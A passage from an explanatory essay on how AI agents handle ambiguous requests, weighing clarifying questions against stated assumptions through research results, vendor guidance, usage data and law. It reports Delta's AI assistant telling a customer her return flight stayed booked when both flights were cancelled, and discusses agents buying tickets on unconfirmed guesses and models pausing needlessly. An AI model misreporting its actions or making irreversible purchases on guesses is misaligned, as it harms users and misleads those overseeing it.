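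How often people leave out a detail is a poor guide to its importance. The version and settings were missing from only 3% of a sample of 112 badly incomplete reports, yet they rank third in importance. Similarly, travellers to Portland may omit the seat far more often than the date, but a missing date would do more harm.

### Questions that users can answer

An agent can ask about something important in a way the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 incomplete reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the incomplete one didn't.

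Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do. "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) was answerable, but "What is the middleware execution order?" was not. "Which Python version?" worked better than "What is the optimal version?", and a request for a ten-line example worked better than "Describe your entire architecture". The differences between answerable and unanswerable questions were small on average, and the full report only approximates what a person knows. Still, the advice carries over easily to travel, where a user can say which city a meeting is in but probably not which fare class has the best refund terms.

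The researchers then trained CLARITI, a question-writing model with eight billion parameters. Its reward was the average of four scores:

reward = ¼ × (new + specific + answerable + relevant)

The first score rises with the share of questions that the report hasn't already answered, the second with the share that aren't generic or repetitive, and the third with the share that the user can answer. The fourth weights each question by the impact shares in the table above. A set of questions that fails one stage gets no points for later stages, so the model can't make up for useless questions by asking easy ones.

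The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports. A simulated user answered its questions using the full report, and the Seed-OSS agent then attempted the repair.

| Who wrote the questions | Questions per report | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

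CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. It made up about three-quarters of the performance gap between incomplete and full reports.

Asking fewer questions was not enough. An early version of CLARITI, before it was trained with rewards, asked 1.5 questions per report, and the agent solved only 24.2% of the problems. A version trained without the answerability score asked 2.5 questions and did no better. The full version did better partly because it asked about different things. About 26% of its questions were about what had gone wrong, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

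Even so, only about 37% of either model's questions asked for missing information that the user had. By that measure, a user would get about three useless questions per report from GPT-5 and about two from CLARITI.

The number of questions also doesn't show how much each one asks for. For a bug that put extra spaces in a PDF, a single question from GPT-5 nano asked for the complete build process, the exact commands, the use of two tools and any custom scripts. CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. An agent limited to one question may ask a compound one, so the limit should apply to the number of facts it requests.

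### Looking before asking

Some questions are unnecessary because the agent can find the answer itself. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three settings using the same 500 software problems. In the full setting, the agent had the original report. In the hidden setting, it had only a vague summary. In the interactive setting, it started with the summary and had to question a simulated user who had the original report.

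Asking questions improved every model's performance, by up to 74% over the hidden setting. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. These figures include problems that the agents would have solved from the summary alone, so they overstate how much of the lost information the questions recovered. The agents were also required to ask. When a neutral prompt left the decision to the agent, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

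Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but the two obtained almost the same amount of information by the researchers' measure. The researchers found that the Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked straight away. In some cases it asked the user which files to change, received the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. Llama asked fewer than three questions, but many were vague, such as whether any workarounds existed, and the user often had no information to give.

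A booking agent with access to the user's calendar should likewise check it before asking when a meeting starts. Checking first can also turn up a question that the agent couldn't have known to ask. *Ask-before-Plan* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a three-day trip from Seattle to San Diego, leaving on March 10. The agent can tell from the message that the number of travellers is missing, but it has to search for flights to find that there are none that day and that it needs to ask about changing the plan.

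*Ask-before-Plan* was an early test of this ability, with 1,000 travel requests. Most lacked details or contained impossible ones, such as a budget of $2,401 for a trip that would cost at least $2,642. A small Llama 3 model, trained to use both the conversation and the search results, correctly decided whether to ask in 99.4% of turns. Without that training, and with only the conversation in its prompt, the same model was correct in 76.8% of turns, so part of the gap must come from the training rather than the search results.

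Even with better questions, the travel plans were rarely usable. With clarification, GPT-3.5's plans met 19.2% of the users' firm requirements, such as the budget, compared with 8.4% without it. Only one plan in 1,000 met every condition of the test. The models tested are long out of date, and none of the requests involved two cities with the same name.

Later tests cover more kinds of work and measure more than whether the agent asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including UserBench (2025), an interactive environment, and HiL-Bench (2026), which penalises both needless questions and failures to ask for help. The paper uses 84 tasks from *LHAW* to study how the value of an answer changes as the agent works, which the earlier tests had left out.

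### Three moments to ask about Portland

The agent booking the Chicago user's flight could ask about the city at three points.

| When the agent asks | What it has learned | Work it loses if it had assumed the wrong city |
|---|---|---|
| Before any work | Only what the message contains | None |
| After checking the calendar and flights | Any appointments in either city, and the fares to both | One search |
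| Just before payment | The exact flight, the total price and the cancellation terms | The choice of flight, and any hotel or car it has planned around the flight |

The advantage of asking immediately is that the user is probably still there. But the agent interrupts the user unnecessarily if it could have found the answer in their calendar, for example from a dinner in Maine on Friday.

Checking the calendar and both sets of flights takes little time and commits the user to nothing. If the calendar doesn't show which Portland the user means, the agent can include fares in its question: "Portland, Oregon (PDX), from $210, or Portland, Maine (PWM), from $160?" A user going to Oregon who thinks $210 is too much can say so in the same reply, so the agent doesn't need to ask about budget separately. If the agent expects the checks to take several minutes, it can ask right away and search flights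 to both cities while it waits.

The agent knows the most when it is ready to pay, but if the user then answers "Maine", it has to start again, and the fare to Maine may have risen in the meantime. Confirming at this point is still worthwhile, but if the agent spotted the ambiguity several steps earlier, it would have been much better to ask then.

### Experiments on late answers

Gulati and colleagues begin with a simple model of why late answers lose value. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact. They propose that:

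value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Suppose the agent has checked the calendar, searched for flights to Oregon, picked one and found a hotel. Three of its four actions depend on the city, so C is 3/4 and an answer now keeps at most a quarter of its original value. That limit is too low here because the formula treats every dependent action as lost, even though the agent can repeat a search in seconds and hasn't paid for anything. An answer that arrives before the first payment should keep most of its value, however many searches came before it.

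To measure the effect, the researchers gave agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing fact partway through, in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the fact, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed it was missing.

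The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the request doesn't specify what the agent should produce, and a missing input means it doesn't specify which data to use.

| Missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
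| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal almost immediately did nearly as well as those that had it from the start. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through the work lost most of the benefit, and those that learned it 70% of the way through got none. Late answers were far more useful on SWE-Bench Pro, the software-repair tasks. Even agents that received the goal 90% of the way through succeeded much more often than those that never received it.

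The paper's abstract claims that an answer that arrives after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this for every kind of information tested. On the third set of tasks, TheAgentCompany, agents did so badly even with full instructions that timing made little visible difference. Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

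Later answers did lead to more wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions before the answer that didn't appear in runs with full instructions rose from zero when the answer came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. The agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions, so these figures are upper limits on the waste.

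For a trip with several bookings, the destination probably behaves as a goal does on MCP-Atlas, because the flight, hotel and car all depend on it. A frequent-flyer number affects only the payment page, so the agent can ask for it near the end without losing any work.

The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A booking agent that asked this late might already have chosen a flight and a hotel before asking which Portland the user meant.

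In the same sessions, GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as whether to use first-quarter data for the financial year or the calendar year. Claude's questions were broader, such as what format the user would like. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. This shows that asking specific questions doesn't make up for being unable to do the task. It doesn't show that broad questions work better, because the models differ in too many other ways.

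### Going ahead on a stated assumption

An agent can avoid the wait by stating an assumption and continuing. Wen and colleagues studied how often research agents do this and how good the resulting reports are. They first examined real conversations in which researchers had to reword a question to get a useful answer. The original questions most often lacked a limit (such as a period or place), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing tests, making 1,922 incomplete versions. They call the method UNDERSPEC-DR.

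DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered the questions. Another model labelled each run by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. The table gives the results on two of the tests for questions with all the removable details taken out.

| Agent and test | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
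| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4, ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents usually failed to recognise that information was missing, and their answers were worse as a result. When a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

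Wen and colleagues then compared the quality lost when agents stated an assumption with the quality lost when they were unaware that a detail was missing. They did this in four conditions, one for each of three kinds of missing detail and one with all three missing. Runs with stated assumptions lost more quality in three of the four conditions.

This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. As the researchers suggest, an agent may be more likely to notice a gap when the gap is serious. Some invented numbers show how this could produce the same result. Suppose 100 questions have a mild gap that costs 5 points and 100 have a serious gap that costs 20, whether or not the agent states an assumption. The agent notices 10 of the mild gaps and 50 of the serious ones, and states an assumption each time. The average losses are:

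stated an assumption: (10 × 5 + 50 × 20) / 60 = 17.5 points

unaware: (90 × 5 + 50 × 20) / 140 ≈ 10.4 points

The runs with stated assumptions look much worse even though stating the assumptions had no effect. If each statement had improved the answer by 2 points, those runs would still have lost 15.5 points on average and looked worse than the unaware runs.

The comparison also pools the three tests and three agents. Stated assumptions were much more common on DeepResearch Bench than on ResearchQA, so the two groups contain different mixtures of questions, scored in different ways. A fairer experiment would have the same agent answer each question twice on the same assumption, once stating it and once not.

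Even that experiment would not test the main reason for stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. Wen and colleagues scored the first answer against the complete question and gave no user a chance to reply. In one case they replaced the name of a fungus that traps worms with "a fungus". DR Tulu wrote that it would cover two kinds of organism, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who read that could have supplied the name and received a better answer.

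### What a stated assumption should contain

The label in UNDERSPEC-DR covered any explicit assumption, whether or not the agent named an alternative or invited a correction. A useful one needs four things: the meaning the agent chose, the main alternative, how to change it, and by when. Suppose the Chicago user wants to fly in ten days' time and the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours. If the agent buys the ticket at 3 p.m., it could write:

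"I've booked Portland, Oregon (PDX), not Portland, Maine (PWM). If you meant Maine, reply 'Maine' by 2 p.m. Chicago time tomorrow and I'll cancel for a full refund. The fare to Maine may have changed by then."

A user who is skimming might not realize there was a choice if the message said only "Portland, Oregon," so it also names Maine. The user can correct the assumption with one word, which is as easy as answering a two-way question. The deadline is an hour before the airline's, so the agent has time to cancel, and it includes the time zone because the user may be travelling.

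The message can be shorter when less depends on it. During a search, "Searching Portland, Oregon, not Maine. Tell me if that's wrong before I book" is enough. If the ticket is non-refundable, or the user is unlikely to read the message in time, the agent should ask or get confirmation before it pays.

A research agent should state its assumption before it starts searching, when the user can correct it in one sentence, rather than deep in a finished report. An agent that has made several assumptions about a trip should state the city first and leave out trivial ones, such as the seat row and meal, because the user may stop reading before learning that the agent assumed the city was in Oregon.

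The agent must also be able to act on the reply. Some agents don't read new messages until they finish a task. If the user writes "Maine" while such an agent is booking the hotel, it will still reserve a room in Oregon. The agent should check for a correction before every step that spends money, and the developer should make sure that "Maine" triggers the cancellation.

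## What deployed agents are told to do, and what they do

A traveller who asks an agent for a flight to Portland sees few of the instructions that determine whether the agent asks which Portland they mean. The company that trains the model decides how it should generally handle unclear requests. The developer of a booking service adds a prompt for that job, and the airline or payment company may impose its own rules.

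### Rules for the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. If a user's intent is unclear, the model should offer "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. When it acts as an agent, it should lean towards caution and limit the irreversible effects of a misunderstanding. But it should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and not bother them with trivial questions.

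OpenAI's document mostly weighs against booking the Oregon flight, though a model could use the rule about average people to justify it. The document lists ticket purchases among the side effects a model must control, and where doubt remains, it calls for an assumption that would be acceptable in every plausible scenario. No single ticket would suit both the Oregon traveller and the Maine traveller, but a free hold on the Oregon flight might be acceptable to both, because someone who meant Maine could let it lapse.

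OpenAI accepts that users don't want to approve every step of a trip, so it wants the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London with meetings near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the model lists the dates, three hotel nights, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers nonstop flights, then asks whether to go ahead. Canary Wharf rules out London, Ontario, so the model doesn't need to ask which London. But the list names only the departure airport, San Francisco, so the user could approve it and still arrive at a London airport far from Canary Wharf.

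OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. These limits would stop an agent from spending $5,000, but the form has no field for a destination, which would have to go in the free-text notes. "Portland" would be as ambiguous there as it was in the request. OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because people who have to confirm trivial actions get used to confirming everything.

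These rules have the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, so a developer's prompt can't override them. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention ambiguity. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests to measure how closely the models follow them.

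Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026. It wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person wastes time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Both companies would therefore let an agent guess during a search but have it stop before an irreversible purchase. OpenAI relies more on a scope the user has approved, and Anthropic more on the model's judgement.

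### Advice for developers

OpenAI's advice to developers has been less cautious. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a sample prompt for developers who want an agent to work with fewer interruptions. The prompt tells the agent not to ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". Instead, the agent should proceed on the most reasonable assumption and document it after finishing. OpenAI repeated the advice in a short guide to coding with GPT-5.

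An agent that followed this prompt would buy the Chicago user a ticket to Oregon and then mention that it had assumed Oregon. By then, the user might not be able to undo the purchase. The reason given in the prompt, that the agent can adjust later, usually holds for edits to a text file but not for a non-refundable ticket.

The same OpenAI guide has a better rule for shopping. It advises developers to have the agent ask the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before a checkout or payment than before a search. The cost rule supports this, since a $2 question is worth asking before a $300 purchase even if the agent is 99% sure of the city. But if a wrong search wastes only 50 cents' worth of time, the agent should never ask before searching, because the question costs more than the mistake.

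A developer who copied the sample prompt and added "always confirm the city before paying" would give the agent contradictory instructions. OpenAI warns that GPT-5 handles these badly because it spends effort trying to reconcile them. In OpenAI's example, a prompt for scheduling medical appointments forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent but also instructs the agent to assign a slot without contacting the patient.

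Later guides changed the advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that the model respond to an ambiguous request by either asking one to three precise questions or presenting two or three interpretations with their assumptions labelled. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* again advises making assumptions, but they should be "reasonable, reversible", and the agent should state them. It should stop to clarify only if it is blocked, the scope of the task changes significantly, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive.

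OpenAI wrote these prompts partly because GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model in that family, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Most of the experiments on language models, by contrast, found that they asked too little. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model waits or how often waiting turns out to be right.

An agent can misapply the word "reversible." It might treat a ticket purchase as reversible because the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, and buy the ticket without asking. But the user can cancel only if they notice the purchase in time. A developer could avoid this problem by telling the agent to treat every payment as irreversible.

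Developers may also copy only part of the guide. One of its sample prompts tells the agent not to second-guess itself or stop with a partial answer "unless there is no way you can proceed". This prompt asks for reversible assumptions but, unlike the longer one, doesn't tell the agent to stop before an irreversible action.

Old instructions can also remain in a prompt after a developer switches models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to carry over every line from earlier prompts, because those prompts often specify too much. A booking service that added "do not ask the human" for GPT-5 might still have that line several models later, and its customers would have no way to know.

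### Code edits and plane tickets

Not asking can be sensible in a code editor. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that the model sometimes slowed down longer tasks by stopping for clarification or next steps. According to OpenAI, Cursor's developers told the model that users would see its edits as proposed changes they could reject, so it should "almost never" ask whether to proceed with a plan and should instead attempt the plan and let the user judge the result.

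The user still confirms the work, but does so later and with more to look at. A programmer may find it easier to judge a finished edit than to answer an abstract question about how to make it. Rejecting the edit is easy unless the agent has built a lot of other work on it.

A booking agent could use this method up to the payment page. It could choose the flight, fill in the passenger's details and show the completed page for the user to accept or reject. This would work like a proposed edit in Cursor, as long as the page showed the state. Once the agent has paid, the user can't reject the booking unless the fare allows cancellation.

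Coding agents can take irreversible actions too, such as deleting a file that has no backup. OpenAI's guide recommends a much lower threshold for asking before deleting a file than before searching through code. So a developer should decide separately for each tool whether the agent asks or guesses by default. If all coding agents guessed and all travel agents asked, a coding agent could delete the wrong folder, and a travel agent would ask before every search.

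### Asking without stopping work

Many agents ask the user questions through a tool call. The application displays the question, perhaps with a button for each answer, and returns the reply to the model. Because the question arrives as a structured command, the application can record it and block payment until the user answers.

OpenAI describes an asynchronous version of such a tool for GPT-6.2 that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. After asking "Oregon or Maine?", a booking agent could look up fares to both cities and check when the user is free on Friday. The developer should still block the payment tool in ordinary code until the user answers, in case the model treats the payment as independent of the answer.

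### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best figures on what agents do in real use. The researchers studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026, and could follow its sessions from start to finish. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents that run on Anthropic's models, but could see only the individual calls. For privacy reasons they couldn't read the underlying records, so they had Claude classify them and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

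Anthropic divided Claude Code's work into turns, each of which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

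This could mean that Claude Code recognises when it is unsure. But complex tasks involve more decisions, so an agent that asked at random points would also ask more questions on them. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which it plans before changing anything, may also affect the numbers.

The researchers grouped the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped.

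| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These percentages are shares of the times Claude Code stopped, so the 13% is not the share of vague requests it asked about. Calculating that share would require knowing how many requests were vague. Some of the choices between approaches may also have been questions about what the user meant.

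New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. The most common reason, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or make a correction. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted for this reason in about 3% of their turns (0.09 × 0.32). Claude Code had probably guessed when it should have asked in some of those cases and made a mistake in others.

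Experienced users also let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for programming, where the user can read and test the code before releasing it. It would be a poor way to supervise a purchase, because the agent can buy a ticket with one tool call, leaving the user almost no time to interrupt.

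The data include few purchases. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the larger sample, and e-commerce made up no more than a few per cent. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, but the true figure is probably lower because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Questions that never appear in the logs

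Usage logs record the questions an agent asked, but not which questions it should have asked. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests, of which 100 are ambiguous. One asks a question on 50 of the ambiguous requests and none of the clear ones. The other asks a question on five of the ambiguous requests and 45 of the clear ones. Both logs contain 50 questions, although the first agent guessed on 50 ambiguous requests and the second guessed on 95.

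Interruptions don't reveal wrong guesses that an agent makes silently, because users can interrupt only when they notice a mistake. If the agent wrongly books a trip to Oregon and the user finds out at the airport, the log will still record a short session that ended with a successful payment, as it would if the guess had been correct.

A company could estimate how often its agent fails to ask a necessary question by putting that question to a random sample of users. Suppose an agent is about to make 10,000 bookings without asking anything. The company could pick 100 of them at random, ask each user to choose the destination from a list before payment, and compare the answers with the agent's guesses. If four users chose a different city, the estimated error rate would be about 4%, although with only 100 answers the true rate could easily be 2% or 8%. The list has to include both Portland,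 Oregon, and Portland, Maine, because a user who sees only "Portland, right?" will say yes whichever one they meant.

### Three ways to find a flight to Cancún

Researchers have studied travel agents built on language models far less than coding agents, so most of the evidence about them comes from product tests and complaints. A writer for the travel magazine Afar asked Google's Gemini agent, part of a $20-a-month subscription, to find a nonstop flight to Cancún from any airport in the Washington, D.C., area, with specific dates and rules about bags.

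The agent clicked through Google Flights for 21 minutes and found a JetBlue flight for $767. It stopped at the traveller details page, filled in the form with information the writer gave it, and stopped again to ask whether to buy the ticket. Google's AI Mode, a search tool that answers questions but leaves the booking to the user, found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. Meta's Muse agent found the same lower fare in three minutes, explained the trade-offs between two options, and asked whether the writer was ready to book.

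Both agents asked for approval before spending money, in line with their developers' general advice. The test doesn't show what either would do with an ambiguous city, because Cancún refers to one obvious destination and the request allowed departure from "any airport". The test was also run only once on each product, so the times and fares might be quite different on another day.

An agent that takes 21 minutes also has more reason than a fast one to ask about the city at the start, because the user may have gone to lunch by the time the agent asks for approval.

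Some airlines do not let AI agents complete bookings on their own. United Airlines announced that it was blocking AI agents from booking flights for customers, Afar reports. Delta and Southwest let approved agents help find or book flights, but the traveller has to sign in and complete the checkout with the airline. In each case, a person sees the itinerary before it is booked and could notice a wrong city.

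The airlines may have made these rules for commercial reasons rather than to prevent mistakes. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told Afar that airlines lose the chance to sell better seats and extra services when an agent completes the booking. They also risk losing their direct relationship with the customer. United's block stops even an agent that has already asked which Portland the traveller wants.

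Most travellers don't seem ready to hand over the final booking step. In a survey by the travel research company Skift, 2% of leisure travellers said they were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket. By contrast, nearly half of the air passengers in a 2026 survey by the International Air Transport Association had used AI to plan trips and look for flights.

### A flight home that Delta's assistant cancelled

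An agent can also understand a request and still give a false account of what it did. In August 2026 a Delta customer, Colleen McCarthy, posted a complaint about Delta Concierge, an AI assistant in the airline's app. She had booked a return trip from New York to Los Angeles with air miles and wanted to cancel only the outbound flight. The assistant replied that it had cancelled that flight and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked," according to the reply reproduced by View from the Wing.

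The refund confirmation McCarthy posted lists both flights and shows that Delta returned all 32,400 miles. She said Delta's staff then told her they couldn't help and that she would have to pay almost twice as much for a one-way ticket home. This is one passenger's account, supported by screenshots, so it can't show how often the assistant makes this mistake.

Gary Leff, who writes the blog, suspects that the assistant cancelled the whole ticket because the two flights were part of a single booking. Keeping one of them may have required Delta to reissue the ticket at a new price. He thinks the language model then described what McCarthy had wanted without checking what the reservation system had done. This is a guess, but it would explain both the message and the refund.

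McCarthy's request wasn't ambiguous, at least as Leff describes it, so asking what she meant wouldn't have helped. The assistant could have prevented the loss by telling her, before it cancelled anything, that keeping the return flight would change the price. Afterwards, it should have reread the reservation and reported which flights remained.

The same precaution applies to Portland. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Portland, Maine, but the model mistakenly enters PDX, the code for Portland, Oregon, in the tool call. If the model then writes the confirmation from the conversation, it may write "Chicago to Portland, Maine", and the user will unknowingly approve a ticket to Oregon. The application itself should instead display the city, state and airport from the flight it is about to buy. After payment, it should display those details from the airline's booking record.

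Human agents make this kind of mistake too. Leff describes a Virgin Atlantic agent who cancelled a passenger's confirmed business-class seat without permission. The airline first said it couldn't fix the problem, then let the passenger buy a replacement at the airline's expense. Leff points out that a faulty automated process can repeat a mistake on thousands of bookings, whereas a bad human agent damages one at a time.

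### What a payment record can prove

When a user and a company disagree about a purchase, they need a record of what the user authorised. A card payment record shows the amount and the seller but not what the user asked for. Muse pays through Stripe, a payment company, so that the agent never sees the card number. This protects the card but does not affect whether the agent picked the right city.

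Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to record more. It uses mandates, which are digital records with a cryptographic signature, so anyone can check who signed them and whether they have changed since. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. If the user wants the agent to buy something later without them, they sign an intent mandate in advance that describes what they want and sets conditions such as a maximum price.

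Whether a mandate would settle the argument about Portland depends on what it contains.

| What the user signed | Tickets that fit | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheapest flight to Portland on Friday, up to $300" | Oregon and Maine | The user authorised a flight to a Portland |
| "Cheapest flight to Portland, Oregon, on Friday, up to $300" | Oregon | The user authorised Oregon, if they read the description |
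| A cart with a $210 flight from ORD to PDX | That flight | The user approved that flight, but perhaps not knowingly |

Under the first mandate, an agent could buy either ticket and show that it had stayed within its instructions. The signature would prove that nobody had altered the word "Portland", but not which Portland the user meant. The second mandate is more useful because somebody has already resolved the ambiguity. If the agent added "Oregon", the user had a chance to correct it before signing, as with any other confirmation.

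The cart is the strongest evidence of what the user agreed to buy, but it can mislead about what they meant. A traveller who doesn't know airport codes might sign for a flight to PDX, in Portland, Oregon, while expecting to land in Portland, Maine. To make the record useful in a dispute, a booking service would need to include the full place name, the user's original message, and any clarifying question and its reply.

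### Who pays for the wrong Portland

The answer depends on whose agent made the mistake. If it was the airline's own, the airline will struggle to blame the software. Air Canada tried a similar argument after its chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares. According to View from the Wing, a Canadian tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible for what it told customers on its website. The 2024 decision doesn't bind courts in the United States or Europe, and it concerned false information rather than an unclear request, but a court elsewhere could still find the reasoning persuasive in a case like McCarthy's.

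If a traveller's own agent books the wrong city, the airline has still sold the ticket the agent ordered. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows software to form a contract as long as its action is legally attributable to the person it binds. A traveller who gave an agent a card and told it to book a flight would find it hard to argue that the purchase was not attributable to them. The traveller would normally bear the loss at first, unless the fare terms or the 24-hour rule let them cancel.

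Other American protections fit the situation badly. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a person undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. Here the traveller's own agent made the mistake, and the airline's website probably showed it a review page. Federal law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but an agent with permission to buy a flight to Portland arguably had authority to buy either ticket.

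The traveller could then try to recover the money from the company that provided the agent. That company's terms may disclaim responsibility for mistakes or limit what it has to pay. A court could treat the company like a human travel agent and ask whether the guess was a reasonable reading of the request and whether the AI agent should have checked first. Or it could treat the company as the seller of a tool the traveller chose to use, and ask whether the tool worked as promised. American courts haven't settled which approach applies.

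In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide services to consumers with reasonable care and skill. It has separate rules on the quality of digital content, and it restricts contract terms that try to avoid either duty. A booking agent might count as a service, as digital content or as both. A traveller could argue that a careful service would never buy a non-refundable ticket without asking which Portland they meant, but no established rule requires this.

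Travellers who book a package, such as a flight and a hotel together, have a clearer right. The EU's 2015 Package Travel Directive makes a trader who agrees to arrange a package liable for errors made during booking, except those attributable to the traveller, and UK regulations of 2018 contain the same rule. A dispute about Portland could therefore depend on whether the traveller caused the error by leaving out the state or the trader caused it by not asking. A traveller who buys only a flight isn't covered.

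The EU's new product liability rules won't help much either, because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a wasted fare. The rules apply to software, including AI systems, that goes on sale after December 9, 2026. The European Commission also proposed a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Several parties may have contributed to a single wrong ticket. The model's developer may have recommended a prompt that discouraged questions, the booking service may have copied it, and the traveller may have approved a summary that showed only PDX. The law on how to divide the loss among them isn't settled yet. Most travellers won't go to court over a few hundred dollars, so the booking service's refund policy is likely to matter more.
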